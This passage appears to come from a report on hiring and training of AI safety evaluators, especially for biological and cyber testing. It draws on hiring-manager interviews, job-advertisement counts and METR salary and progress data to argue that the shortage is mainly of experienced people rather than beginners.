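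Many employees who could have been included don't have a published background. METR named 25 technical staff in November 2026, but only three of them are in the sample. The other six METR people in the sample either have left or are not on that list. Apollo Research's *Team* page gives names and job titles but no earlier careers.

Mueller and Donoughe reported that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025. The AIxBio fellowship in Cambridge and MATS's Biosecurity track didn't exist then, so their absence from these profiles isn't evidence against them. The sample does suggest that employers could build evaluation teams without specialized programs, by hiring scientists and engineers who learned evaluation on the job.

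### Why a trained graduate may not get hired

The formulas assume that employers can hire more people when programs train more. MATS's John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that many AI safety organizations can't. They have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, and each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before supervision suffers. Employers therefore look for people who can work with little help from the start. Some larger organizations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for new posts.

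When nobody has time to correct a hiring mistake, employers rely heavily on people they trust who have worked with the candidate. This makes a fellowship valuable even to someone who learned little, because a mentor can vouch for them. It also puts a good virologist without such contacts at a disadvantage.

Many fellowships are too short to give employers the evidence they want. According to the interviewees, employers often can't tell from a three-month project whether someone works independently or does well only under close supervision. MATS's extension could help, since a fellow who stays another six to twelve months has more chances to choose problems and recover from mistakes.

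Some interviewees wanted a shorter, four-week trial used only for hiring. It would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Such a trial could show whether someone fits a particular team, but how independently an evaluator works might not become clear until an experiment failed or a result needed a new explanation.

AI is also taking over some of the work juniors used to do. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when an AI agent writes badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Coding agents can increasingly do a new evaluator's usual first tasks, such as adapting a benchmark or fixing an agent's tools. Teams that hand all this work to agents will save money now but may later have trouble finding people with the experience to check it.

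The interviews covered AI safety in general, so some of this may not apply to biological and cyber evaluation. For example, a penetration tester with ten years of experience is new to AI evaluation but isn't junior. The interviewees also said that expertise in evaluating language models could get an outside fellow considered for a research job at a leading AI company.

MATS has an interest in these conclusions, since it runs a fellowship and asked for donations in the same post. But its criticism of three-month projects is more credible because it applies to MATS's own main program. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, based on fewer interviews, similarly found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently, and that they would accept a strong record from outside AI safety. BlueDot also has an interest, since it then recommended its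 own course as the way into the field.

### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements also suggest that beginners have few openings. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. About four of the roles (6%) were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. Eleven advertisements specified a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years.

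The 6% figure is uncertain because it depends on a narrow definition of "accessible." According to the website's *Method & limitations* (2026) page, a role counted as accessible only if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow," or if the advertisement asked for no more than two years of experience. A "Research Engineer" role with no stated minimum didn't count. Nearly half of the roles had neither a senior title nor a clear sign of being open to beginners. If employers would have considered beginners for all of them, the accessible share would be about 54%. Given what hiring managers say they want, the true share is probably much closer to 6% than to 54%, but the count doesn't establish that.

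It also gives little information about evaluators. The website's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 24 of the 69 roles were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and 15 at the Center for AI Safety. Only 21 were at organizations that mainly test models: 12 at Apollo, six at UK AISI and three at METR. Some of those 21 may have been in operations or policy, and SecureBio wasn't on the roster.

An earlier count of job advertisements had a similar result for entry-level jobs but not for senior ones. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, found relatively few advertisements at either level. It notes that employers often fill senior posts without advertising them. Both counts could therefore understate the demand for experienced people, and neither includes the number of applicants per job.

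Cybersecurity trainees have more alternatives. An analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. Most of those jobs probably involve protecting the company rather than testing its models. Someone who finishes a cyber evaluation project could easily take one, which would help security but lower the share of trainees who become evaluators.

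### Whether testers have trouble filling posts

Some employers' statements suggest that there are jobs for more qualified evaluators. CAISI cited a severe shortage of candidates, although that was standard wording for its hiring authority. SecureBio has won a multiyear grant that allows it to hire, and contracts to work on biological evaluations for CAISI and the EU AI Office.

METR's salaries are another sign of demand. In August 2026, METR advertised a job running evaluations, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, at $286,000 to $503,000. In its listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR said that it might pay very experienced researchers much more than its normal range. But METR has to compete with AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a high salary does not necessarily mean that a post is unfilled.

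METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes strong interest from candidates. METR hired researchers from leading PhD programs and gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. None of these testers has published how long its vacancies stay open or how many go unfilled, so the claim of a general shortage rests mostly on what hiring managers say.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the shortage is of experienced people. An organization can reject hundreds of beginners and still have nobody to lead its biological evaluations. In that case, training more beginners would increase the number of graduates in the formula but lower the share who get evaluation jobs, so the number of entrants might hardly change.

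METR's contractors avoided the problem by doing paid work that METR needed, which let its managers watch them for longer than a typical fellowship lasts before offering them permanent jobs. A fellowship graduate who can't get hired as an evaluator might do well to look for contract work on benchmarks or evaluation software.
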